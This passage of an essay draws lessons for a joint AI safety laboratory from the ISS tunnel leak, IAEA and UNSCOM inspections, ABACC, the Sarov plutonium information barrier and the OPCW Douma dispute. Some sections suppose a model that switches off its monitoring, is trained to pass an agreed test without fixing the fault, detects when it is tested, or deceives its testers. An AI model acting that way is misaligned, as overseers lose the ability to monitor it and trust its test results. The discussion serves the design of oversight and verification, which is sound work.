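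The agencies' public accounts were compatible but stressed different things. Roscosmos wrote on Telegram that cosmonauts had found two possible leaks, had sealed one and were preparing to seal the other. It said there was no threat to the crew and that "NASA astronauts" had moved to the Crew Dragon, but did not mention that a Russian had gone with them. NASA did not explain the plan to cut the bracket until six in the evening. By then an unnamed senior NASA official had given Reuters the new leak rate, as South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reports.

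Fedyaev's position is the closest the station comes to the divided loyalty of a secondee. He worked for Roscosmos, which considered the repair safe enough to attempt, but took shelter on the orders of NASA, which did not. No public account suggests that he objected or that Roscosmos held his compliance against him. It probably helped that he was following a safety procedure and did not have to say which agency he believed. Similar standing instructions could make it easier for staff at a joint laboratory to act on a warning.

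### Closing the tunnel

Within two weeks of the aborted repair, Gizmodo reported that Russia had told NASA it would give up the tunnel. This would mean closing the hatch for good and unloading cargo ships through other ports.

At a Houston press conference reported in early August, Dana Weigel of NASA said that nobody was seeing any leak after Roscosmos's latest repairs, according to Dexter (2026) in *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* ("The Russian module of the ISS is no longer losing air").

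By late October, however, Roscosmos was reportedly preparing to close the tunnel permanently. Rabie attributes this to Anatoly Zak, a journalist who follows the Russian space programme. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian analyst citing his own sources, claimed that NASA had pressed Roscosmos to close it. Neither agency had announced the decision, and NASA did not answer Rabie's request for confirmation.

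The plans for the next cargo ship fit these reports. Geekweek Interia's *Rosyjski robot humanoidalny leci na ISS. NASA nie podała nawet godziny startu*, a Polish article published on 24 November 2026, the day the ship was due to launch, describes unusual docking manoeuvres to avoid the leaking tunnel. By then, Roscosmos had restricted information about its launches, apparently because of drone attacks on one of its launch sites. When reporters asked for the launch time, a NASA manager declined to give it and referred them to Roscosmos.

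NASA presumably knew the time, since its astronauts were on the station the ship was heading for. Even with the United States and Russia on opposing sides of a war, the agencies could share operational details that they would not give the public. This helps them run a station together, but it also means that outsiders learn about a fault only when one of the agencies discloses it or a body such as the inspector general makes it public.

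### Why the engineers disagreed

The experiments on criticising one's own group suggested that experts would give less weight to findings from the other country. The leak looks like an example, because the two technical teams exchanged findings about the same cracks for years and their views still divided along national lines.

Even without national distrust, the agencies' interests would have divided them in the same way. Roscosmos would lose a port if the tunnel closed. It attributed the cracks to vibrations on the station, whereas NASA attributed them partly to the metal and how Russian factories had worked it. NASA had less to lose from closing the tunnel, and it was responsible for astronauts who would be in danger if Roscosmos was wrong. NASA also wanted to use the station until at least 2030, while Russia had committed only until 2028, so a slowly growing crack mattered more to NASA.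 National distrust may have deepened the disagreement, but the leak is not enough evidence to tell by how much.

The engineers also had no test that could predict when a crack might suddenly spread, although they could measure the loss of air and neither agency disputed for long that the tunnel was leaking. An alignment failure could divide a joint laboratory in much the same way. Researchers from both countries might agree that a model had switched off its monitoring in four test runs, but disagree about whether this was a quirk of the test or a sign of how the model would behave in use.

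They would probably also feel less urgency than the agencies did. Seven people could have died if the tunnel had burst, including at least two from each main partner, and each agency could see that its own crew was at risk. A model's developers may be thousands of miles from the people it harms, and those people may all live in only one of the two countries.

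## Nuclear inspection: whom inspectors answer to and what they may reveal

NASA could not make Roscosmos prove that the leaking tunnel was safe, and the two agencies had no outside body whose verdict both would accept. Governments have tried harder to solve this problem for nuclear material. They let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive plants to check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons, provided the inspectors keep quiet about most of what they see. These checks have relied on international staff who promise not to take orders from any government, on neighbours who inspect each other, and on machines that measure a secret object and show only whether it passed.

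### What an IAEA inspector may say, and to whom

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors are international civil servants. Under Article VII of the IAEA's statute, the Director General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and member governments promise not to try to influence them. Staff may not disclose any "industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work.

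Inspectors' duty of secrecy is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so they cannot withhold a finding from their superiors by calling it confidential. They must keep it from everyone else, including their home governments. Under the standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, even within the agency, details about a country may go only to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their work. The agency can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the country agrees.

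Under Article XII, an inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the finding on to the Board. If the Board agrees that a country has broken its undertakings, it must call on the country to remedy the breach and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. But someone first has to decide that a discrepancy amounts to non-compliance, and the statute gives an inspector who disagrees with that decision no channel that bypasses the Director General.

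The Board is made up of governments, including the United States, Russia and China, and has authority over the Director General. Tariq Rauf, a former agency official, told Gevorgyan (2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*) that member states fund the agency and instruct the Director General. No single government can give an inspector orders, but governments together decide what to do about an inspector's findings. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China voting against.

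Governments also have a say in who inspects them. Inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data", but under the standard agreement a country can refuse a particular inspector or object to one later. A country can therefore punish an inspector without the agency's consent by ending their access to the country, though the inspector keeps the job.

### The spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from national governments. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, and Iraqi officials were moving documents and equipment ahead of its visits, so it accepted help from governments. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and from 1996 some inspectors carried scanners that recorded Iraqi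 radio traffic, which friendly governments helped to decode.

Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. According to these reports, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the remote camera system UNSCOM used to watch Iraqi factories, and had not told UNSCOM. American officials admitted working with the inspectors to eavesdrop but said the aim was to find weapons. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied letting it serve any country's spies.

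By then the inspectors had left, hours before the American and British bombing in December 1998, and UNSCOM never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a body whose staff were UN employees and, like the IAEA's staff, were barred from taking instructions from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

UNSCOM had been right about a great deal, and had pieced together a biological weapons programme that Iraq denied until 1995. But Iraq had been calling its inspectors spies for years, and after 1999 nobody could dismiss the charge. A joint AI laboratory would be open to the same suspicion if it took its monitoring software from one member government or filled its safety team with seconded staff.

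### Iran's accusations

Iranian officials have made similar charges against the IAEA, with much less public evidence. The best documented incident is minor. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors visited Iran's Fordow enrichment plant and took some pages of its design questionnaire back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's room at the site. The Director General described the episode in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that taking them had been an oversight, which it regretted.

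The pages described some of the plant's interior. Less than six weeks after the inspection, the United States bombed the plant. In August Iran wrote that the two inspectors had broken the safeguards agreement, and withdrew their designation. The agency called this unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that there had been no breach of confidentiality. Nothing published connects the pages with the bombing. But the agency was judging its own staff, and outsiders cannot check its description of the pages.

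The IAEA could continue inspections in Iran without the two inspectors. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the number of inspectors designated for the country as 122. But the two inspectors' colleagues could see that being careless with documents even once might end their own work in Iran, even if the agency stood by them.

Other accusations were more serious but less specific. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, of giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Okaz reports a member of parliament's claim that Iran had found "suspicious spying chips" in inspectors' shoes. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* linked Grossi to Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and wrote that he should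 face trial and a death sentence if he entered Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi did not directly answer the newspaper and said his priority was to get inspectors back to Iran's nuclear sites. These claims remain unconfirmed, and Grossi could hardly prove that he never passed on a name.

The timing of the agency's work made the suspicion worse. The Board's finding against Iran came on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The finding cannot have set the operation in motion, because an attack on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. But a report that inspectors had helped produce was immediately useful to a government about to bomb the country they had inspected. Iran had already circulated its objections to the agency's findings in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2026, after the United States and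 Israel had attacked again that February, Iran called a new agency report a "tool of political pressure", according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026). The EU, by contrast, praised the agency's work as "professional, independent and impartial" in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026).

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. Iran International quotes Grossi as replying that a national law could create obligations inside Iran but not for the IAEA. In the months after the attack, the two sides negotiated over access and did not discuss the older questions about undeclared nuclear material.

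Iran later let inspectors into undamaged sites but has not let them into the bombed ones. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* gives the agency's account of those visits, early in 2026. The agency later estimated that when the attacks began, on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* reports that by June 2026 the agency could not say how much there was or where it was, and described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has not seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan either. Iran declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors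 were due there the next day, when the bombing began.

The bombing probably did more than any accusation to stop the inspections. The agency itself withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran now refuses to discuss their full return while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran's ambassador argued in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

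That month Iran also raised a complaint that is harder to dismiss. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, reports that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and that Iran wrote to the agency about the need for confidentiality. Few foreigners know more about the programme than the inspectors. The statute forbids them to sell what they know, but $20 million is many times what an inspector earns in a career. A researcher in a joint AI laboratory might well be offered as much.

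### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991. It sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones, so its inspectors are not neutral.

Brazil and Argentina record their nuclear material under a common accounting system. ABACC designates the inspectors and evaluates their findings, according to NTI. Inspectors use measurements, samples and surveillance cameras to check the records against the material at the plant. ABACC's figures for 2025 list 98 inspectors and 45 cameras. The national nuclear authorities supply the inspectors, so the authority responsible for Brazil's uranium also lends staff to check Argentina's.

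These inspectors work for ABACC during missions and for a national authority the rest of the time. This divides their loyalty on paper, but in practice both employers want the same information. Brazil, for example, wants to know whether Argentina is cheating, and so does ABACC. The more likely danger is that the two countries will be too lenient with each other. To guard against this, the IAEA applies its own safeguards in both countries under a further agreement with ABACC and the two governments.

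Reciprocal inspection doesn't require either side to show everything. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect the design. After some months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the machines.

Argentina and Brazil had started to trust each other well before they founded ABACC. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* traces this trust to a 1980 agreement between their military rulers, which led to informal meetings of technical experts. In 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, declared that both countries would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Sarney visited Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's the next year. Brazil also informed Argentina before announcing publicly that it had learned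 to enrich uranium.

This fits the prediction that admitting something awkward can make a rival more cooperative, but Argentina and Brazil were also returning to democracy, had other reasons to end an expensive rivalry, and had no bombs to give up. The United States and China are at a much earlier point, and anyone founding an AI equivalent of ABACC could not count on eleven years of friendly preparation.

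AI inspectors would also learn more that their own governments could use than nuclear inspectors do. An Argentine who checks the uranium at a Brazilian plant learns little of use to Argentina, but an American who tests a Chinese model and finds a way to make it misbehave has found something American intelligence would like to have.

### A detector with three lights

The mass and composition of plutonium from a dismantled warhead are secret because, unlike those of uranium in a fuel plant, they can reveal something about the weapon's design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how inspectors could confirm, without learning these secrets, that such plutonium had gone into storage.

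Their answer was an information barrier, which takes a measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built one, called the AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes the tests, one of which used a canister holding 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, with about 7 parts plutonium-240 to every 100 parts plutonium-239.

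1. Russian staff put the sealed canister in a measuring chamber, inside a room shielded against radio signals, and closed the door.
2. One detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from the canister, which show whether plutonium is present and in what isotopic proportions. Another counted neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240. With both readings, a computer could work out the total mass.
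3. The computer compared the results with three thresholds that the two sides had agreed on. Was there plutonium? Was the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in material made for weapons? Was there more than 2 kilograms?
4. Three lights turned green.

An inspector who saw only the lights would learn that the canister held more than 2 kilograms, but not whether it held 2.1 or 5. The Americans knew the amount because this was a test source. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lights were correct for every item they measured. The thresholds give these patterns for the plutonium sources.

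| Source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The team also tried a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, and the machine did not mistake it for plutonium. The three-day programme did not include a fourth plutonium source, which weighed 2 kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10. Those values were exactly on both thresholds, so a slight error would change what a light showed.

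The barrier also has to keep the readings from leaking out by some other route. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design whose computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone breaks in during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power. To check this at Sarov, the team opened the door of the electronics room while the system was in secret mode, and the system shut down.

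Three green lights show that a canister contains plutonium of a certain kind, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead or that the owner has declared every warhead. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors could never be completely sure a warhead was real without opening it, which no owner would allow, so governments must accept some uncertainty.

### Who touches the machine last

The machine's lights are useful only if both sides trust it. The host, the country that owns the plutonium, worries that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter in it. The inspectors worry that the host has wired it to show green for an empty can. Either side could settle its own worry by building the machine or by checking it last, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that only one side can have the machine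 last.

MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the machine together, so that each knows what every part is for. The host then builds or checks several identical copies and certifies that none of them leaks classified information. The inspectors pick one at random to use and at least one more to take home, where they can take it apart. The spares stay under joint seal. Both sides test the chosen machine together before using it.

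Random selection works because the host doesn't know which copy the inspectors will examine. Suppose the host has rigged five of ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take another home to examine. The chance that they use a rigged copy and examine an unrigged one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. If they take three copies home, the chance that all three are unrigged while the one in use is rigged falls to about 6 percent. The host would then do better to rig only two, but it would still escape detection only about 13 percent of the time. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise a rigged machine when they dismantle one, and that nobody swaps the copies on the way. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

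The Sarov machine was Russian-made, but the two countries had written its specifications jointly and reviewed it at many meetings. It also had an open mode, in which it displayed the full readings for plutonium that was not secret, so the observers could compare them with the known values. The designers split the work between two computers so that this comparison would also be evidence about the machine's measurements of secret items. Information could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not detect whether an item was secret. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that it therefore performed the same operations on every item.

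Even so, the Americans were not allowed in the room. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was not an old recording, they telephoned the operators during the tests and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. At one point they chose which source to measure next. Thron and colleagues say that each such precaution adds confidence, but that together they will generally not give an inspector absolute confidence.

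The barrier had another drawback that matters more for safety reporting, because hiding a secret from inspectors may also hide a malfunction from the people trying to fix it. Two earlier American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in the secret mode, when the machine displayed no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues write that engineers spent much time looking for the causes. They suggested a display of error codes that only the host could see.

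### After New START

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without any inspection of weapons plutonium under its rules. The machine was successfully demonstrated at Sarov seven years later, when there was no longer an agreement under which to use it.

The United States and Russia used simpler barriers when they inspected each other's missiles and bombers under the New START treaty of 2010. The host covered the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. If the host claimed that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could use a basic neutron counter to confirm it. When the inspectors supplied the counter, they had to send it 30 days before the inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between visits.

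These visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and the following February, during its war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation in New START. When the treaty expired in February 2026, inspectors had not visited a base under it for almost six years. The expiry also ended the legal right to inspect, leaving each side to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The neutron counters and covers were not at fault. They let the two rivals check a fact without revealing a design, but inspections also required both governments to be willing.

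### Which alignment findings fit a green light

An information barrier suits questions that both sides have already agreed to ask, and some questions about AI systems are of this kind. A joint laboratory could show whether a training run used more than an agreed amount of computing power, and whether the monitoring software ran without interruption during a test. It could also show whether the model in use is the one that inspectors tested, by comparing short codes calculated from each model's files. A model's code changes if anyone alters its files.

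Known faults are more difficult. Suppose the American half of the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib imagine discovers that its version of the shared model sometimes switches off its monitoring, and wants to know whether the Chinese version does too. The two halves could run the same test on both versions, with a light that turns red if the fault occurs in more than one run in a hundred. Neither would have to reveal anything else about its version. But the test contains the instructions that set off the fault, so if both sides can read it, both learn how to attack the model. If the Americans keep it sealed, the Chinese have to run a program they can't read on their most valuable system. MacArthur and colleagues rule out such black boxes from either side.

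Plutonium is also easier to test than an AI model, because it gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. A developer who knows the agreed test can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. The designers at Sarov could prevent their measuring computer from detecting whether an item was secret. Testers can try to prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, but a capable model may still do so.

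The physicists also had certified samples of plutonium to check their machine against. Alignment researchers could make a rough equivalent by training models to have a particular fault, then checking whether the test detects it. This would show that the test recognises that fault, but a model that had learned to deceive its testers in some other way might still pass.

No test or threshold exists for a fault that nobody has seen before. People find such faults by noticing something odd in the logs, which an information barrier would stop an inspector from reading. For these faults, a laboratory needs people who can see the evidence, and rules like the IAEA's about whom they may tell. An IAEA inspector can tell colleagues in Vienna in full what is wrong with a plant, and can tell the Board as much as it needs to know, but the public hears very little.

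Countries that see the same light may still disagree about what the finding means. If they disagree about why a model switches off its monitoring, they could still agree beforehand, much as in the space station's hatch rule, to take the model offline if it happens in more than 5 percent of runs. Agreeing on the number may be slow. The Trilateral Initiative's experts began work on their instruments in December 1997, and in the autumn of 2001 they still had not agreed how many kilograms of plutonium should turn the third light green.

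## The OPCW's Douma dispute: inspectors' dissent and rival states

IAEA inspectors may report everything they learn about a plant to their superiors, but almost nothing to the public. A similar arrangement broke down at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, after it investigated an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. Two inspectors thought the organisation had left out evidence that cast doubt on a chemical attack. Syria and Russia, which had denied the attack from the start, backed the inspectors. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria over the attack, so they had a stake in the conclusion that chemical weapons had been used. A researcher who disputes a joint laboratory's findings about a model could likewise find one government keen to quote the doubts and another keen to dismiss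 them.

### From the attack to the attribution

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against Douma, reports spread that gas had killed dozens of people there. The rebels who held the town negotiated their surrender the next morning, and a week later the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes. According to the OPCW (2023), its Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the first of the two buildings under investigation until 21 April. By then Russian military police controlled the area.

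The mission could decide whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had done so. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used one, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted that the report did not assign blame.

A separate team began work in June 2019 to identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two yellow cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings. In one building, the gas killed 43 people whom the team could name. The other building was empty, and its cylinder leaked slowly. Syria refused to let the team visit. It had told the OPCW in 2021 that the cylinders no longer existed, so nobody can examine them again.

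Russia rejected the team's authority altogether. The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023) records members discussing the findings. France asked that Santiago Oñate-Laborde, the team's head, explain the technical details, while another member urged colleagues not to question him.

### How the dissent became public

Ian Henderson, an inspector who had assisted the mission from the OPCW's command post in Damascus, wrote an engineering assessment of the two cylinders on his own initiative. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the case against the Syrian government, published it on its website. The OPCW suspended Henderson two days later and had him escorted out of its headquarters, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a detailed account that is hostile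 to the dissenters.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist, was the main author of the mission's first draft report. He left the OPCW in August 2018, when his contract expired. In October 2019, under the name "Alex", he presented his evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents and emails the following month.

Russia made similar arguments before Henderson's assessment appeared online. On 26 April 2019 it sent the OPCW a critique. Al-Bab finds the critique's points about the cylinders so close to Henderson's that Russia may already have seen his paper. The similarity is only circumstantial evidence, since other engineers looking at the same photographs might have raised the same points. The OPCW (2019) answered Russia and Syria in writing in May.

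In January 2020 Henderson addressed an informal meeting of Security Council members. According to a record circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said the team had had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place. He also said that he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter. The next speaker in the record, Maxim Grigoriev, ran a Russian foundation and presented his own investigation of the attack. However carefully Henderson spoke, he had little control over how Russia used his words. Syria also took up the dispute, and that April it sent formal questions about the OPCW's inquiry into the leaks. The OPCW (2020) circulated the questions.

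Russia had already quoted a confidential report to the OPCW out of context. Al-Bab reports that in April 2018 four Russian intelligence agents tried to hack the OPCW's wifi from a car park beside its headquarters. A day later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a laboratory's report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The laboratory had detected a chemical called BZ, which the OPCW had put in a control sample to check the laboratory's work, but Lavrov suggested that BZ was the real poison. A rival could likewise quote one accurate line from an alignment report without the context that explains it.

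The United States, like Russia, has put pressure on the OPCW. In 2002 the organization's members dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, at US insistence, and the International Labour Organization's (ILO) tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Bustani has since supported the dissenting Douma inspectors.

### Whether chlorine killed the victims

The first of the dissenters' three main technical objections concerned how people had died. In June 2018 Whelan and two colleagues went to Germany to consult military toxicologists. *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), an article by a journalist who has campaigned for the inspectors, reports that the toxicologists did not think chlorine fitted the evidence. The victims seemed to have collapsed at once, in piles in the middle of rooms, without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. The toxicologists also raised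 the possibility that someone had staged the attack. The final report mentioned neither their opinion nor the consultation.

The OPCW answered the medical question in 2023. Its attribution team consulted a toxicologist who had not worked on Douma before, and concluded that the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Two independently developed computer models of how the gas spread supported this conclusion. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports Director-General Fernando Arias's explanation of why people had not escaped. Gas had collected in the basement, but people who climbed the stairs because they knew chlorine was heavier than air were moving towards the leaking cylinder.

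Maté objects that the new toxicologist assessed only selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos of the dead. He also says the OPCW has never explained why it left out the first opinion. Of the three objections, this one has received the least complete answer.

### Whether the samples showed chlorine gas

Whelan also argued that the levels of trichlorophenol in samples from the scene were no higher than in the natural environment. If so, the samples would provide little evidence of whether a chlorine attack took place.

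The attribution team's answer depends on which compounds formed and where. Chlorine gas disappears within hours, but first it reacts with phenols, compounds present in materials such as concrete, adding chlorine atoms to them one at a time. Household bleach can add three, which makes trichlorophenol, so someone faking an attack with bleach could have produced that compound. Adding a fourth, which makes tetrachlorophenol, takes something as reactive as chlorine gas, and the team found no scientific report of bleach doing it.

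Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint chips near the cylinder in the other building. They found only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms across the street from the first building, and no reportable amount of any of these compounds in a control sample 20 metres from that building's entrance. Some pesticides contain a little tetrachlorophenol, but they contain much more pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not find alongside it.

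In another test, a laboratory exposed pieces of wood from the buildings to concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol they produced. Wood that had already reacted heavily had less left to react, so its trichlorophenol level rose only about fivefold, while the level in lightly exposed wood rose as much as a hundredfold. In the first building, samples from floor level had been more heavily exposed than samples from about two metres up. This pattern would be expected from chlorine gas, which is two and a half times as heavy as air, and would be hard to imitate by splashing bleach.

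A third party collected the concrete that contained tetrachlorophenol, and the team had to reconstruct who had held the sample until a laboratory received it more than three months later. This weakens the evidence from the concrete, but the OPCW's own inspectors collected the pillow cover and the paint. Together, the results are strong evidence that chlorine gas was present in both buildings.

Much of this analysis was new in 2023. It supports the 2019 report's conclusion but does not show that the report had adequately justified that conclusion when Whelan complained about it.

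### Whether the cylinders fell from the air

Henderson thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. One lay on a bed below a hole in the roof, and the other lay on a rooftop balcony, over a hole into the room below.

The OPCW first cited the mission's mandate to explain why Henderson's paper was left out. Arias said the paper "pointed at possible attribution", SABC News reports, and the OPCW told Henderson to give it to the new attribution team. This explanation is not very convincing, because evidence that the cylinders had fallen would also have pointed to a culprit, and the mission had consulted outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

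The attribution team later addressed the technical dispute by simulating almost 80,000 trajectories, commissioning drop trials from two outside institutions and considering whether someone could have carried the cylinders in. It concluded that a helicopter had dropped them. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that the investigative website Bellingcat and other independent experts reviewed the leaked papers and found that they did not undermine the mission's conclusions.

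On the evidence now public, the OPCW is probably right that the cylinders released chlorine in both buildings. Whelan's position was more cautious than many of his supporters suggest. In his own account of the dispute, Whelan (2026) writes that his first letter to Arias was not meant to settle whether an attack had happened. Al-Bab notes that Whelan's draft report treated both a chemical attack and a "non chemical-related incident" as possible.

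### Evidence since the Syrian government fell

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government has let the OPCW back in. Inspectors had visited more than 20 suspected sites by spring 2026. In May 2026 the organisation disclosed a cache of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs that September. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme by October.

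These discoveries make the old government's denials less believable, but they concern its whole weapons programme and do not settle what happened in Douma. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urges Syrian prosecutors to be similarly careful and to bring chemical weapons charges only when they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

### Whether the inspectors had a fair hearing

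Internal reporting seems to have worked the first time Whelan tried it. Maté writes that in June 2018 Whelan discovered that officials were about to release a rewritten version of the draft, and stopped them by emailing a protest. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives a milder account, in which he raised some concerns and then confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed with the interim report.

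By his own account, Whelan wrote to Arias in March 2019, after the final report came out, and received no reply. In April he tried to arrange a meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands, but the chief of cabinet wanted to see his concerns in writing first. Whelan thought this official had a conflict of interest because the official had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the airstrikes. Arias wrote back in June and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement, but did not address his concerns.

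In August, Whelan emailed two colleagues who had been with him in Germany. They forwarded his message to the chief of cabinet, who answered, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". The same day, the OPCW told Whelan he was a suspect in the leak of Henderson's assessment.

The OPCW had some reason to discount Whelan's views. He left six months before the final report came out, and investigators found that the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months. Henderson had not seen all the witness interviews, laboratory results and outside experts' assessments either. But Whelan had attended the meeting with the German toxicologists, so he could ask why the report left it out without seeing the later evidence.

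The inquiry into the leaks lasted from July 2019 to February 2020. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, but Henderson refused to take part and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected. The investigators found that both men had broken secrecy rules, but lacked enough evidence to say that either had given the assessment to the website. Arias told member states that the two "are not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again.

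Whelan challenged the sanction at the ILO tribunal and won in late 2025. According to Almassian, a commentator sympathetic to Whelan, the judges found that the OPCW had not properly told him the charges, and they set aside its disciplinary decisions and awarded him 20,000 euros in damages and 2,000 in costs. Al-Bab says Whelan had originally asked for 350,000. Judgment 5122 did not decide what had happened in Douma.

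Whelan's supporters called the ruling a vindication, while his critics pointed out that it was only about procedure. They are right about what the judges decided, since the tribunal deals with employment disputes. But the case also revealed information that years of public argument had not. To defend itself, the OPCW submitted the email about not engaging with him. It also complained that his letters to Arias contained secret information from toxicologists that was "not included in the Final Report". Maté treats this complaint as an admission of a cover-up, though it confirms only that the information was omitted, not why.

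The experiments on criticism suggested that when member states are in conflict, colleagues will start to question an internal critic's motives. That happened here, although Arias accused the inspectors of stubbornness, not of working for Russia. The dissenters questioned motives too, and Whelan believes that a few senior people served "the interests of powerful external actors". It is hard to tell how much the rivalry between states contributed, since managers contradicted in public may question their critics' motives anyway.

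### Whether they were entitled to disclose

The OPCW's rules require staff to sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave, and only the Director-General can release them. Within the organisation, staff may share confidential information only with people who need it for their work. Investigators found that Henderson had shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need it for theirs. He had also given university professors a USB drive containing documents in the most secret category, after telling them the OPCW had officially engaged them. Whelan had discussed similarly secret material with staff after he left. According to Maté, the OPCW even held Whelan's two letters to the Director-General against him.

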